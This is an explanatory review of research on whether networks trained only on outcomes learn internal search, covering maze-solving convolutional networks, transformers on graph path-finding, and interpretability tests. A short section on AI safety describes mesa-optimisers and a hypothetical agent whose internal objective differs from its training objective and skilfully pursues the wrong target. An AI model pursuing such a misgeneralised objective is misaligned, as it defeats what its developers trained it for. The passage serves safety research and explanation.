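# Whether neural networks trained only on outcomes learn internal search, and how to tell

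## Outcome-only training, search and the tests used to find it

Neural networks can learn to solve mazes from examples alone. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained networks on 50,000 pictures of mazes, each drawn on a nine-by-nine grid with one coloured square for the start and another for the goal. Each picture was paired with a second one that marked the shortest route. The network classifies every pixel as on or off the route, and training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, to reduce the average error over the pixels. The researchers counted a maze as solved only if every pixel was correct, and the trained networks solved more than 97 per cent of new mazes of the same size.

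Outcome-only training scores a network's answers or results and supplies no steps of a solution method, so nobody specifies how the network gets from the maze to the route. It could use a textbook method, such as spreading out from the start until it reaches the goal, or working from both ends toward the middle. It could also use a large stock of visual patterns that nearly always pick out the right pixels. The questions of what the network computes and how anyone could find out arise for every network trained this way.

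### What each training signal leaves open

The route pictures are labelled answers, the simplest signal of this kind. For a closely related set of mazes, Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth*, produced the labels with Dijkstra's algorithm, a classic method that works outward from the start. The labels contained only the finished route, not the order in which the algorithm visited the cells, so a network could match every label by working backward from the goal or by erasing whatever is not part of the route.

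A reward provides less information. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) describes a network that moves a mouse through a maze one step at a time. During training, the network received a reward of +10 whenever the mouse reached a piece of cheese. The reward didn't specify a route or show which moves deserved credit. Even the goal was partly ambiguous, because the main network was trained with the cheese always somewhere in the top-right five-by-five squares, so heading for the cheese and heading for the top-right corner would have earned about the same reward.

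Outcome-only training can also include rewards before the end of a task. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing four boxes onto four targets. The network lost 0.01 points per step, gained 1 for each box it pushed onto a target, lost 1 for each box it pushed off a target and gained 10 for finishing the puzzle. These points depend on the state of the board, not on any step of reasoning. Even a box pushed onto the wrong target earns a point, including when it makes the puzzle unsolvable.

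Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word of a text. The score depends only on that word, not on whether the network prepares for later ones. Such training can still produce internal structure that the training signal doesn't specify. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts the best-known case, Othello-GPT, a small network trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Its developers never gave it the rules or a board, but they could read the full position from its internal activity. When they edited this internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal in the edited position. However, tracking the current position is different from searching through future ones. Training on ordinary text is also hard to classify as outcome-only, because some text contains worked solutions, and a model that learns to predict them is trained on the intermediate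 steps.

The last kind of signal is the final output of an outside search program. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used the engine Stockfish 16 to value the legal moves in positions from 10 million chess games, then trained networks to predict those values. The training data did not include the continuations Stockfish explored to compute them. The best network does no explicit search, yet it reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on the chess site Lichess, which is grandmaster level.

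A network may reach the same verdicts as a search without carrying out a smaller version of that search. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) uses "internalization" for a change of weights after which a system carries out a procedure in far fewer steps than before, and gives Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959 and Google's AlphaGo Zero as examples. Under this definition, the shorter version is the same procedure by assumption, but that is what needs to be shown.

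Searchformer, which *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) mentions among earlier work, was trained to imitate the steps of the search algorithm A*, not only on outcomes. Signs of A* inside it would therefore be weak evidence about what networks learn without being shown search steps.

### Flood fill by hand

A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output. Each layer turns one set of numbers into the next, and these intermediate numbers are the network's hidden state. In a convolutional network, the usual kind for pictures, the hidden state is a stack of grids called channels, which keep the layout of the picture and hold one number per position. Some networks apply the same block of layers many times in a row with the same weights. Each application is a recurrent step, which passes its hidden state to the next. The maze networks of Schwarzschild and colleagues repeat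 a block of four layers, with one layer before it and three after, so a forward pass with 20 recurrent steps is 84 layers deep.

This kind of repetition suits flood fill, which marks a starting cell and then repeatedly marks every open neighbour of a marked cell. In the five-by-five maze below, S is the start, G is the goal, # is a wall and a dot is an open cell. Moves go up, down, left or right.

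```
S . . # .
# # . # .
. . . . .
. # # # .
. . # G .
```

Mark S in round 0. In round 1 its only open neighbour joins, in round 2 the next cell along, and by round 4 the flood has reached the centre. There it splits, and both branches advance together. Writing in each cell the round that marked it gives:

```
0 1 2 # 8
# # 3 # 7
6 5 4 5 6
7 # # # 7
8 9 # 9 8
```

The flood reaches the goal in round 9. By then every open cell has a number, including seven that lie on no useful route, so flooding alone does not identify the route. A second stage has to start at the goal and move repeatedly to a neighbour whose number is one lower until it reaches 0, which recovers the nine-move route.

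A convolutional network can run this exactly. Earle, Togelius and colleagues (2023), in *Pathfinding Neural Cellular Automata*, wrote the weights by hand. One channel holds the flood, and each step applies the same rule to every cell:

```
new mark = start + own mark + marks of 4 neighbours - 6 x wall
           (then clamp the result to between 0 and 1)
```

An open cell with one marked neighbour gets 1 and joins the flood. The wall in the second row and second column eventually has three marked neighbours, so its sum is 3 - 6 = -3, which clamps to 0, and the wall stays dry. Another channel counts how long each cell has been wet, and the backward trace uses those counts. Earle and colleagues also let a second flood start from the goal. In the maze above, the two floods overlap after five rounds instead of nine, and the trace outward from the meeting point is also shorter, so the whole process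 takes about half as many steps.

All this shows that suitable weights exist. It gives no assurance that training on finished routes would find them.

### Why depth matters

A three-by-three convolution computes each position's new value from the values at that position and its eight immediate neighbours, so information can travel at most one cell per layer. Suppose a corridor of 20 cells leads off from a fork, and its first cell belongs on the route only if the goal is in the twentieth. That information takes at least 19 layers to reach the first cell. With 18 layers, the output there cannot depend on the twentieth cell, whatever the weights are, and the network can only guess whether the first cell belongs on the route.

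Maze-solving networks benefit from more layers than they need to span the maze in a straight line. *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* reports that eight convolutions cover a nine-by-nine maze and twelve cover a thirteen-by-thirteen one, yet accuracy kept rising past 20 layers. This is probably largely because routes wind, so following a corridor takes longer than crossing the grid directly. Even with spaced-out filters, which cover more ground per layer, recurrent networks improved on the small mazes from 75 per cent at 8 layers to 95 per cent at 20. One would expect this improvement from a step-by-step procedure, but extra layers also allow more elaborate pattern recognition.

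The one-cell limit applies to plain convolutions, not to all networks. The Sokoban network of Bush and colleagues also takes averages and maxima over the whole board and feeds them to every square, so some information crosses the board at once. In transformers, the networks behind current language models, an operation called attention lets one position use information from distant ones within a single layer.

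### Heuristics, look-ahead, search and planning

A heuristic is a shortcut from features of the input to an answer, without working through the consequences. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, give the example of a knight fork, an attack on two pieces at once, which a network might favour purely for its geometry. In a maze, a heuristic could be to take the branch that points toward the goal at each junction. This rule solves the five-by-five maze above without a mistake, turning right at the centre and then down, so the answers alone could not distinguish it from flood fill. A maze whose correct branch first leads away from the goal would distinguish them, because the rule would choose the wrong branch.

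Look-ahead means using information about future moves to choose the present one. Search means generating several candidate states or action sequences and choosing among them by where they lead. Look-ahead is weaker than search because it requires only a single line of play. Jenner and colleagues distinguish the two in their claims about the chess network Leela, which learned from the output of an earlier model's search. They tested whether Leela looks ahead along one line, not whether it compares several lines.

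Flood fill with a backward trace counts as search because it follows both branches and keeps the one that reaches the goal. Dead-end filling solves the same maze without comparing candidate routes, by closing cells with only one open neighbour until only the route remains. So a network could solve mazes with a valid algorithm without searching.

Planning requires more than look-ahead. Bush and colleagues say an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets these plans influence what it does. Older definitions in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains on rewards, also required an explicit world model, a component built to predict what the environment will do next. Bush and colleagues dropped that requirement because it would rule out their Sokoban network by definition.

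The second condition excludes remembered sequences of moves that worked before. *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, a plain-language account of the same work, suggests a way to tell these from plans the network is still constructing. Extra computing time before the first move should improve a plan still under construction, but there is no particular reason for it to improve one the network merely looked up. The third condition excludes plans that form but play no part in the choice.

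A model's written plan is no substitute for these tests. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes a language model that learned noughts and crosses from rewards and wrote out its reasoning. On one board with a single O and six empty squares, its written description included two Os and one empty square. The move was still the best available, so the model probably didn't choose it by searching from the board as described.

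These categories form a continuum. Before reporting any results, a team that trained small transformers on mazes set out hypotheses ranging from memorisation to search. A network might memorise solutions to patterns that recur across mazes. It might store a long corridor as a single unit, or treat everything between two forks as one step with a length attached, which would let it solve a maze with more steps than it has layers. It might extend several paths in parallel and pick the shortest. The researchers expected any learned search to run over heuristics of this kind rather than individual cells, and thought it fairly plausible that no systematic search would appear.

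Trained networks seem most likely to end up in that middle ground. A network that compares two corridors by their stored lengths is searching over the corridors, but the lengths may come from pattern recognition. In that case, asking which candidates the network compares and how it judges them is more useful than asking whether it "really" searches.

### Why AI safety researchers took up the question

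In AI safety, the question goes back largely to Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or similar options for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. This definition is stricter than the three conditions for planning, which do not require an explicitly represented objective. Behaviour alone does not show whether a system is an optimiser. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle because its designer searched for a design that would, but the cap itself runs no search. Training is also an optimiser, and when it produces a network that is one too, they call that network a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below".

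Hubinger and colleagues worry that a network's internal objective may differ from the one used in training. They imagine an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may navigate skilfully to the red objects. A network of pure heuristics could make the same mistake, but an internal search could also find effective routes to the wrong target that never came up in training. The argument assumes that search is enough to give a system coherent objectives, but Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for that.

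### Four ways to look inside

If the answer depends on internal structure, researchers have to examine the hidden state and alter it. For example, the two lower branches of the five-by-five maze both end nine moves from the start, so moving the goal from one end to the other changes the correct turn at the centre but not the length of the route.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a particular fact from the hidden state, such as whether the centre cell's numbers already indicate a left or right turn. If the probe succeeds, and the same probe does much worse on the raw maze or on an untrained network, the information is present in the hidden state, but this does not show that the network uses it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read a coming rhyme from several language models at the end of a poem's first line, but altering the activity at that point substantially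 changed the rhyme in only one of them.

In **activation patching**, the researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies part of the hidden state from one run into the other and measures how the output changes. If copying the centre cell's numbers from the left-goal maze into the right-goal run makes the route turn left, those numbers helped determine the turn. The choice of inputs matters a lot. For example, Jenner and colleagues looked for small changes to a chess position that should affect a network that looks ahead but have little effect on shallow heuristics.

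**Ablation.** Removing or zeroing a component shows what depends on it. If zeroing one channel leaves short routes intact but breaks long ones, the channel may carry the flood fill. Damage can also reduce performance for reasons unrelated to search, so a fair test also removes other components of similar size for comparison.

In **steering**, the researcher changes a network's hidden activity or weights to produce a predicted change in behaviour. Bush and colleagues took the directions their probes had learned for facts such as "the agent will never step here" and added them to the hidden state at chosen squares to try to make the agent take the long way round. They repeated the experiment with random directions of similar size to check whether any change of that size would have the same effect.

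## Transformers trained on graph paths: what depth allows and what training finds

A maze is a kind of graph, a set of points (vertices) connected by links (edges). Graphs are convenient for testing transformers because an experimenter can list the edges in random order, without a picture that shows which vertices are close together. Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers on a basic path-finding task. Each input lists the edges of a graph and names a start and a goal. The edges run one way and never form a loop. The network must name the next vertex on a path to the goal, and training scores only that vertex.

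Simple proofs have the same structure. Suppose that mammals have fur and are warm-blooded, that anything with fur sheds, and that anything warm-blooded can shiver. A proof that Alice, a mammal, can shiver should first establish that she is warm-blooded. It could instead establish that she has fur, but that leads only to the conclusion that she sheds. Both first steps follow from what is given, so only their consequences show which one to take.

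Saparov and colleagues measure the difficulty of a problem by its look-ahead length, L:

```
L = the smaller of
    - the length of the path from start to goal
    - the length of the longest other branch that leaves the start
```

Both lengths are 2 in the example about Alice, so L is 2. The second length matters because a network can sometimes rule out the wrong branches without finding the goal. If the goal is ten steps away but every wrong branch stops after two, following each branch for two steps is enough to identify the right one, and L is again 2. L is a property of the problem, whatever method a network uses to solve it.

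### Doubling the reach at every layer

Flood fill advances one step per round. A transformer can go faster by using attention to copy from distant positions. Take a chain of nine vertices, with edges from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and so on up to 9. In the first layer, each vertex stores its successor, which is in the edge list. In every later layer, each vertex finds the farthest vertex in its own set of reachable vertices and adds that vertex's set to its own. The farthest vertex each one can reach then grows like this:

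```
from vertex     1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9
after layer 1   2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9  9
after layer 2   3  4  5  6  7  8  9  9  9
after layer 3   5  6  7  8  9  9  9  9  9
after layer 4   9  9  9  9  9  9  9  9  9
```

In layer 3, for example, vertex 1's set already contains 3 and vertex 3's set contains 5, so the network adds 5 to vertex 1's set. One layer later, it copies vertex 5's set into vertex 1's, which then includes the end of the path. A flood from vertex 1 would have needed eight rounds. Path merging, as Saparov and colleagues call this scheme, is faster because each layer updates every vertex's set at once, so vertex 5's set already includes the end when the network copies it. A network with n layers can cover 2^(n-1) steps this way.

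The network answers by picking a neighbour of the start whose set contains the goal. This counts as search, although it explores everything in parallel and never backtracks.

The same calculation can be written with matrices. Let A be a grid of numbers with a 1 in row i and column j if an edge runs from i to j, and with 1s along the diagonal so that a walk may also stay where it is. Multiplying A by itself gives

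```
(A x A)[i,j] = sum over every vertex m of A[i,m] x A[m,j]
```

A term in this sum is 1 only if i reaches m in at most one step and m reaches j in at most one step, so the sum is positive exactly when i reaches j in at most two steps. Squaring the result gives positive entries for all pairs within four steps, and squaring again extends this to eight. In the nine-vertex chain, the entry for row 1 and column 9 first becomes positive at the eighth power of A.

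### What depth allows

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, showed that transformers can decide whether a graph is connected using a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the graph's size. Standard graph neural networks, which pass messages only along the edges of the input graph, need a number that grows as a power of the size. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, showed that for any number of layers d, some transformer with d layers can decide whether a path connects two given vertices in any graph with up to 2^((d-20)/2) vertices. Forty layers are enough for 1,024 vertices, and sixty for about a million.

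Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, found an exact limit for a simplified model. A standard transformer adds each layer's output to the numbers in the hidden state. Their "disentangled" transformer appends the output instead, which makes the computation easier to trace. The model directly receives the matrix A of a graph whose edges run both ways, and must decide for every pair of vertices whether a path connects them. Each attention layer multiplies three copies of its input together. If the input covers paths of one step, the first layer's output covers paths of three steps and the second layer's covers paths of nine.

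With L layers (L here does not mean look-ahead), suitable weights therefore give perfect answers on every graph with a diameter of at most 3^L. The diameter is the largest number of steps between any two connected vertices. If no weight is negative and the graphs are large enough, every L-layer model fails on some graph with a diameter of 3^L + 1. This limit also held in experiments where Ye and colleagues allowed negative weights. Trained models were at least 99 per cent accurate on pairs up to 9 steps apart with two layers and up to 27 steps apart with three, but were unreliable beyond those distances.

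*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* proves that a transformer can also use depth to look ahead during depth-first search. Depth-first search follows one branch at a time, stepping back to try another when it runs out of unvisited vertices, until it finds the goal. The transformer writes out one vertex of this search per forward pass. Before each move, it uses its layers to check whether the goal can be reached through an unvisited neighbour within a set number of steps, called the horizon. If so, it moves to that neighbour. Otherwise it follows the ordinary depth-first rule. For every k of at least 3, some k-layer transformer can do this with a horizon of 1 + 2^(k-3) steps. Three layers prepare the records and make the final choice, and each layer between them doubles the distance covered.

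| Layers | Path merging from a list of edges | Matrix powers in the simplified model | Horizon of the depth-first policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 steps | 9 steps | none given |
| 3 | 4 | 27 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 81 | 3 |
| 5 | 16 | 243 | 5 |
| 6 | 32 | 729 | 9 |

Growth is exponential in each column, but the actual reach depends heavily on the input format and on how many layers are used for bookkeeping. A longer horizon also doesn't guarantee a short route. The depth-first policy tests only whether the goal is within range, so it may choose a neighbour four steps from the goal over one two steps away.

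Like the hand-written flood fill, these constructions show only that suitable weights exist. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* also contains a theorem about training, but it applies to a two-layer model with its first layer fixed in advance, trained on written-out depth-first searches rather than on answers alone.

### Training can miss a solution the network could express

An early maze experiment shows how wide this gap can be. In *Critical Percolation as a Framework to Analyze the Training of Deep Networks*, Ringel and de Bem (2018) designed a convolutional network and proved that, with the right weights, it would flood a maze exactly. They then trained it on mazes labelled only "solvable" or "unsolvable". On 16-by-16 mazes, three of seven runs that started from positive weights learned a version of flooding that spread in a checkerboard pattern. This version sometimes missed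 the exit, giving an error of about 9 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

When the weights could also start out negative, none of 14 attempts got the error below 44 per cent. The network did slightly better than guessing by using the walls near the exit, which was always at the centre, because mazes with many walls there are less often solvable. It did not use the starting point.

Saparov and colleagues tested how much the choice of training examples matters, using six-layer transformers and graphs of up to 41 vertices. Their "naive" examples were random graphs in which the goal was nearly always close, with L usually 1 or 2 and almost never above 6. In their "star" examples, several chains of equal length led out from the start, and the goal was at the end of one of them.

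For the "balanced" examples, they chose L evenly across its range and built the graph to match. They also removed clues that could let a model answer without searching. In a plain star, for instance, the start is the only vertex with no incoming edge, so they attached a chain leading into it and added extra vertices and edges throughout the graph.

The network trained on naive examples did badly when L was larger, even at values such as 5 that occasionally appeared in its training data. The network trained on star examples did reasonably well on balanced problems and less well on naive ones. The network trained on balanced examples was nearly perfect on all three kinds. All these networks had the same architecture, so a lack of layers did not cause the naive network's failures.

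### Reconstructing the computation

To find out which method the networks had learned, Saparov and colleagues traced how information moved through them, one input at a time. Each attention weight determines how much one position copies from another. Starting in the last layer, they set each weight feeding the answer to zero, then to a large value, and marked it as important if the network's confidence in its answer dropped enough. They repeated this in the earlier layers, looking for weights that affected either the answer or the weights already marked.

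Next, they used a form of activation patching to find what each important operation depended on. They replaced a vertex's name in the input with an unused one, or blanked out a position, and checked whether the operation changed. Finally, they assembled the operations from the first layer upward, keeping an operation only if earlier operations could account for its inputs and its result reached the answer. They counted an input as explained if, for every vertex on the path from start to goal, an unbroken series of path merges carried that vertex's information to the output.

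Path merging explained almost all the examples in the trained networks, and the method didn't find it in an untrained network. This is good evidence that the networks merge paths, but weaker evidence that they do nothing else, because the analysis discarded operations that didn't fit the expected types. Saparov and colleagues accept that the networks may also use other algorithms or heuristics on some inputs.

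The learned version was also less efficient than the one in the nine-vertex table, because many merges joined sets smaller than the largest available at that layer. This probably explains why a network trained on balanced problems with L up to 12 could solve problems with L of 13 and 14, but none longer. Six layers of full doubling would have covered 32 steps, but 12 steps don't require it, so training didn't push the network to learn it.

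### Larger graphs, larger models and the right data

Saparov and colleagues trained an eight-layer network 14 times at each graph size, from different random starting weights, and the share of runs that learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew. They then trained networks of widely varying sizes on graphs of up to 31 vertices. The larger networks reached a mediocre solution sooner, but model size had no clear effect on how much training it took to find a good one. Letting the network write out a depth-first search reduced the number of layers it needed, but it still had difficulty as the graphs grew.

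They concluded that simply scaling up transformers won't produce robust search. The evidence is limited because they varied graph size at only one model size, and varied model size only on fairly small graphs. They leave open the possibility that much larger models might succeed. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports that larger models learned more easily on grid-shaped graphs, but graphs made of many disconnected chains stayed hard. Each training example in that study gave a single pair of vertices and whether a path connected them, with no graph in the prompt, so the two results are not directly comparable.

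Ye and colleagues later gave a more specific account of when training fails. They trained standard two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 vertices. The networks were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind, but failed on nearly every graph made of two separate ten-vertex chains or two separate, fully linked clusters. The chains have a diameter of 9, the most that two layers can handle, so the architecture did not cause the failures.

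The explanation is a shortcut in which the network can score a pair of vertices by multiplying their numbers of edges. This uses the fact that two vertices with many edges are usually connected in a random graph. Ye and colleagues proved that if a simplified model has no negative weights and treats all vertices alike, its weights split into two parts. One part computes the matrix powers by combining information only between linked vertices, while the other computes the shortcut by adding up information across the whole graph.

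Suppose a two-layer model trains on a graph in which two connected vertices are 12 steps apart. Matrix powers reach only nine steps, so strengthening that part of the model cannot improve the answer for this pair. Training strengthens the shortcut instead, which does improve it. Graphs with separate pieces have the opposite effect, because there the shortcut connects well-linked vertices that have no path between them. The model therefore keeps the shortcut if the training data contain many connected pairs beyond the model's reach, but without such pairs, training can reduce it to zero. The proof assumes random graphs and a modified measure of error, as well as the restrictions on the weights.

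The remedy is to leave out graphs that are too hard for the model. When Ye and colleagues trained a one-layer simplified model only on graphs within its limit, nearly all its weight went to the algorithmic part. With the same filter, standard two-layer transformers generalised to the separate chains and the separate clusters. The filter can also be too strict. A one-layer model, whose limit is 3, did best when trained on graphs with diameters up to 3. With a maximum of 2, it failed on longer test chains. With a maximum of 4, it struggled to learn the algorithm at all, though a small share of graphs beyond the limit did no harm.

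This result is compatible with the one about larger graphs. Eight layers of path merging cover 128 steps, and a graph of 41 vertices allows an L of at most 20, so the networks were more than deep enough for the balanced examples. They most likely failed because the solution is hard to find by small adjustments to the weights. In both studies, the training examples could determine whether a network learned an algorithm or a shortcut. Neither study shows how to get a network to learn the algorithm reliably on large graphs given as a list of edges.

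### When showing more of the answer makes learning harder

In those experiments the target was a single vertex or a yes or no for each pair. A network can also be trained on the whole route, but Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) showed in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* that this can hinder learning. They trained language models to write out the arm of a star-shaped graph that leads from the centre to the goal. Only the first vertex requires a choice between arms. In standard training, the model predicts each vertex with the correct earlier ones in view, so it can get every vertex after the first right by looking up which edge leaves the previous one.

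They call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. Once a model has learned the cheat, training on the rest of the route no longer helps it learn the first choice, and it guesses an arm at random.

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, confirmed that standard training fails even on stars with nine vertices, then found several small changes that make the task learnable. One is to hide some of the earlier vertices during training. When the previous vertex is hidden, the model can no longer find the next one by looking up a single edge. It has to work back from the goal, at first over a short distance, which gives it practice on part of the full problem. Frydenlund argues that the star is hard because it has no such easier parts, and that preventing the shortcut is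 not in itself essential. The modified tasks still became harder as the stars grew.

### Climbing a tree from the goal

In trees with many forks, some choices are easier than others because the fork is closer to the goal. This may be why Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) had no trouble training a model on complete routes in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*. Their six-layer transformer was trained on 150,000 trees, each with 16 vertices and at most two children per vertex. Given a tree's edges, its root and a goal at the end of a branch, it wrote the entire route correctly for 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new trees.

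It works backward from the goal. Suppose the route is 1, 4, 7, 9, where 1 is the root and 9 is the goal. In the first layer, each child's position copies the name of its parent, and the last position in the input copies the goal. In layer 2, the last position finds the edge that ends at 9 and copies the parent, 7. Layer 3 does the same for 7 and finds 4, and layer 4 finds 1. The next vertex to write is 4, the root's child on this route. The five layers after the first can climb at most one edge each, or five in total.

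Linear probes supported the first step. A probe at a child's position scored 0.11 out of 1 at identifying the edge before the first layer and 1.00 after it. To test the climb, Brinkmann and colleagues used causal scrubbing, a stricter method related to activation patching. If layer 3 writes the vertex two edges above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that share that vertex, even if the trees differ elsewhere. When they swapped outputs between such trees, the model kept close to 100 per cent of its performance on routes of up to five edges.

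Longer routes need other mechanisms. While the last position climbs from the goal, positions that carry no useful information, such as commas, climb from other vertices in the tree. The model then joins these partial routes where they overlap, much as in path merging. Replacing the partial routes with those from another tree had no effect on performance when the goal was up to four steps away and very little at five steps, but seriously harmed it beyond that.

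The last two layers also apply a heuristic that favours children of the current vertex that have children of their own. If the goal is several steps away, the next vertex can't be the end of a branch, so this rule often removes a wrong option without finding the goal. This small network therefore uses an exact procedure for short routes and combines merged routes with informed guessing for long ones. The analysis is limited to inputs that listed the edges from the branch ends up to the root, although Brinkmann and colleagues trained the network on shuffled edges.

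The backward climb is an algorithm, but it is hardly search, because each vertex in a tree has only one parent and climbing from the goal never requires choosing between candidates. Networks trained on mazes without loops could use the same fact, since those mazes are also trees.

### Correct routes from distances alone

A graph with loops can have several paths back from the goal. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to write shortest paths in graphs of up to ten vertices, most of which contain loops. The models were about 99 per cent accurate on graphs not used in training, yet the researchers found no sign of a standard step-by-step algorithm such as Dijkstra's. The models seem to place the edges on a kind of map and then move across it towards the goal.

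The map resembles one from spectral graph theory. The method gives each edge a number as its coordinate, so that edges sharing a vertex get similar numbers but the edges don't all get the same one. These numbers are an eigenvector of a matrix called the graph Laplacian, and further eigenvectors supply further coordinates.

If the nine-vertex chain has two-way edges, the simplest version of this method gives its eight edges the numbers 0.98, 0.83, 0.56, 0.20, -0.20, -0.56, -0.83 and -0.98. Suppose the current vertex is 4 and the goal is 9, whose only edge has the number -0.98. The edge back to vertex 3 has 0.56, which differs from -0.98 by 1.54, and the edge forward to vertex 5 has 0.20, which differs by 1.18. The forward edge is closer, so the rule moves to vertex 5 without having to trace the path from 5 to 9.

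Cohen and colleagues measured the distances between edges in the model's hidden state after the first layer. In a model with four attention heads, these distances had a correlation of 0.92 with those on the spectral map. In the second layer, some heads attended to the edges at the current vertex and others to the edges at the goal, which are the two sets the rule compares. The researchers then programmed the rule without a neural network, and it found shortest paths in 99.32 per cent of test cases.

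That score makes the rule look more complete than it is. One coordinate was enough for about 80 per cent of graphs, but the others needed more, and the number varied. A similar score also doesn't mean that the model and the rule make the same mistakes. The best additional evidence is a prediction that, to represent the full map, the hidden state should need at least as many numbers per position as the graph has edges, which is at most 45 for ten vertices. Models with 64 numbers learned the task and a model with 32 failed, although it succeeded when the graphs had no more than 25 edges. But many other methods would also need room for every edge. The researchers did not alter the map inside the model to see whether its route changed, so the evidence is mainly correlational.

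The architecture probably influences which solution training finds. *MINAR* (2026) describes a graph neural network trained to predict shortest-path distances. An automated analysis isolated a small set of its components that carry out the Bellman-Ford algorithm. Bellman-Ford repeatedly updates each vertex's distance using those of its neighbours, which suits a network that passes messages along edges. However, the same analysis found a shortcut in a network trained on both Bellman-Ford and a simpler search algorithm.

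A network with a learned map can also succeed where networks usually fail to learn the long chain of steps. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) tested a model on the star-shaped graphs that ordinary language models fail on. They had the model memorise one huge graph in its weights, edge by edge, rather than giving it a new graph in each prompt. They also trained it to name the first vertex on three quarters of the arms. On the remaining arms, which no training example had shown from end to end, it named the right first vertex with up to 100 per cent accuracy, in graphs of up to 50,000 vertices.

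The model appears to avoid working back from the end of an arm one edge at a time, which would take up to ten steps inside a single forward pass. During training, the vertices of each arm moved close together in the model's internal space, so it only had to pick the neighbour of the centre that best matched the goal. This arrangement formed even when Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained only on single edges, though it took much longer to form than a simple lookup table of the same edges. When they froze the vertices at random positions to prevent this arrangement, the models failed to find the first vertex.

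## Whether more computing steps solve harder problems

The transformers in those graph experiments have a fixed number of layers, so they can't run for longer on harder problems. Researchers can run a recurrent network for longer by repeating its block of layers more times after training. This allows a test that doesn't require access to the hidden state. If the network runs a step-by-step procedure such as flood fill, extra recurrent steps should let it solve problems it would otherwise fail, especially those with long routes. Extra steps should have no effect or make the answer worse if the network relies on patterns tuned to a fixed number of steps.

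### From small mazes to larger ones

Schwarzschild and colleagues ran an early version of this test on networks trained on nine-by-nine mazes, using new mazes of thirteen by thirteen. For comparison, they trained feed-forward networks with the same kinds of layers but separate weights for each block. At equal depth, the recurrent networks solved more of the larger mazes:

| Depth in layers | Recurrent | Feed-forward |
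|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.7% | 7.9% |
| 24 | 14.0% | 12.4% |
| 28 | 20.0% | 14.7% |
| 36 | 23.0% | 17.7% |
| 44 | 29.7% | 22.5% |

These gaps are modest, and both kinds of network failed most of the mazes. Adding steps after training made a bigger difference. Networks trained with 20 recurrent steps solved about half of the larger mazes in 20 steps and more than 70 per cent in 25. On mazes of the training size, extra steps lowered the success rate by a few tenths of a per cent.

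More steps also let each output pixel depend on a larger area of the maze, which could explain the improvement even if the network had learned no procedure. A second task, prefix sums, helps separate the two explanations. The network receives a string of bits and must report, at each position, whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. After training on 32-bit strings, recurrent networks solved more than 90 per cent of longer ones when they ran for extra steps. Feed-forward networks deep enough to cover the same stretch of string did far worse. Among networks of 132 to 528 layers, the best result on 40-bit strings was 53 per cent.

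Passing the test is not evidence of search, because a network can pass it on prefix sums by moving along the string and switching its answer at every 1, without comparing alternatives.

### Running for thousands of steps

However, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) found in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* that the accuracy of such networks collapsed when they ran for far more steps than in training. They called this failure overthinking and made two changes to prevent it.

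The first is recall. The original networks receive the maze only at the start, and each later step works from the previous hidden state. If an error damages the record of the walls, the network cannot restore it. With recall, the block receives the picture of the maze again at every step.

The second change is to the training score. The researchers run the network for a random number of steps, then continue from the resulting hidden state for another random number of steps and score the answer. Only the second run affects the weights. The two runs never exceed 30 steps combined, but the network cannot rely on doing something special at a particular step, because the second run may start from any stage of a partial solution. Training still uses only outcomes, since the score depends only on the finished route. For mazes, this progressive loss made up only 1 per cent of the total loss, and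 the rest came from ordinary 30-step runs.

All the networks in this comparison trained on nine-by-nine mazes. The figures give the best average accuracy at any number of steps:

| Network | 13-by-13 mazes | 59-by-59 mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 38.2% | 0% |
| Recurrent, neither change | 85.6% | 0% |
| Progressive loss only | 86.1% | 0% |
| Recall only | 99.9% | 82.7% |
| Both | 99.9% | 97.3% |

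These averages exclude networks that did not reach 99 per cent accuracy in training, including one in five of the maze networks with recall. The best networks also solved 74 of 100 mazes measuring 201 by 201. Of the 26 failures, 20 had a single wrong pixel out of 166,464.

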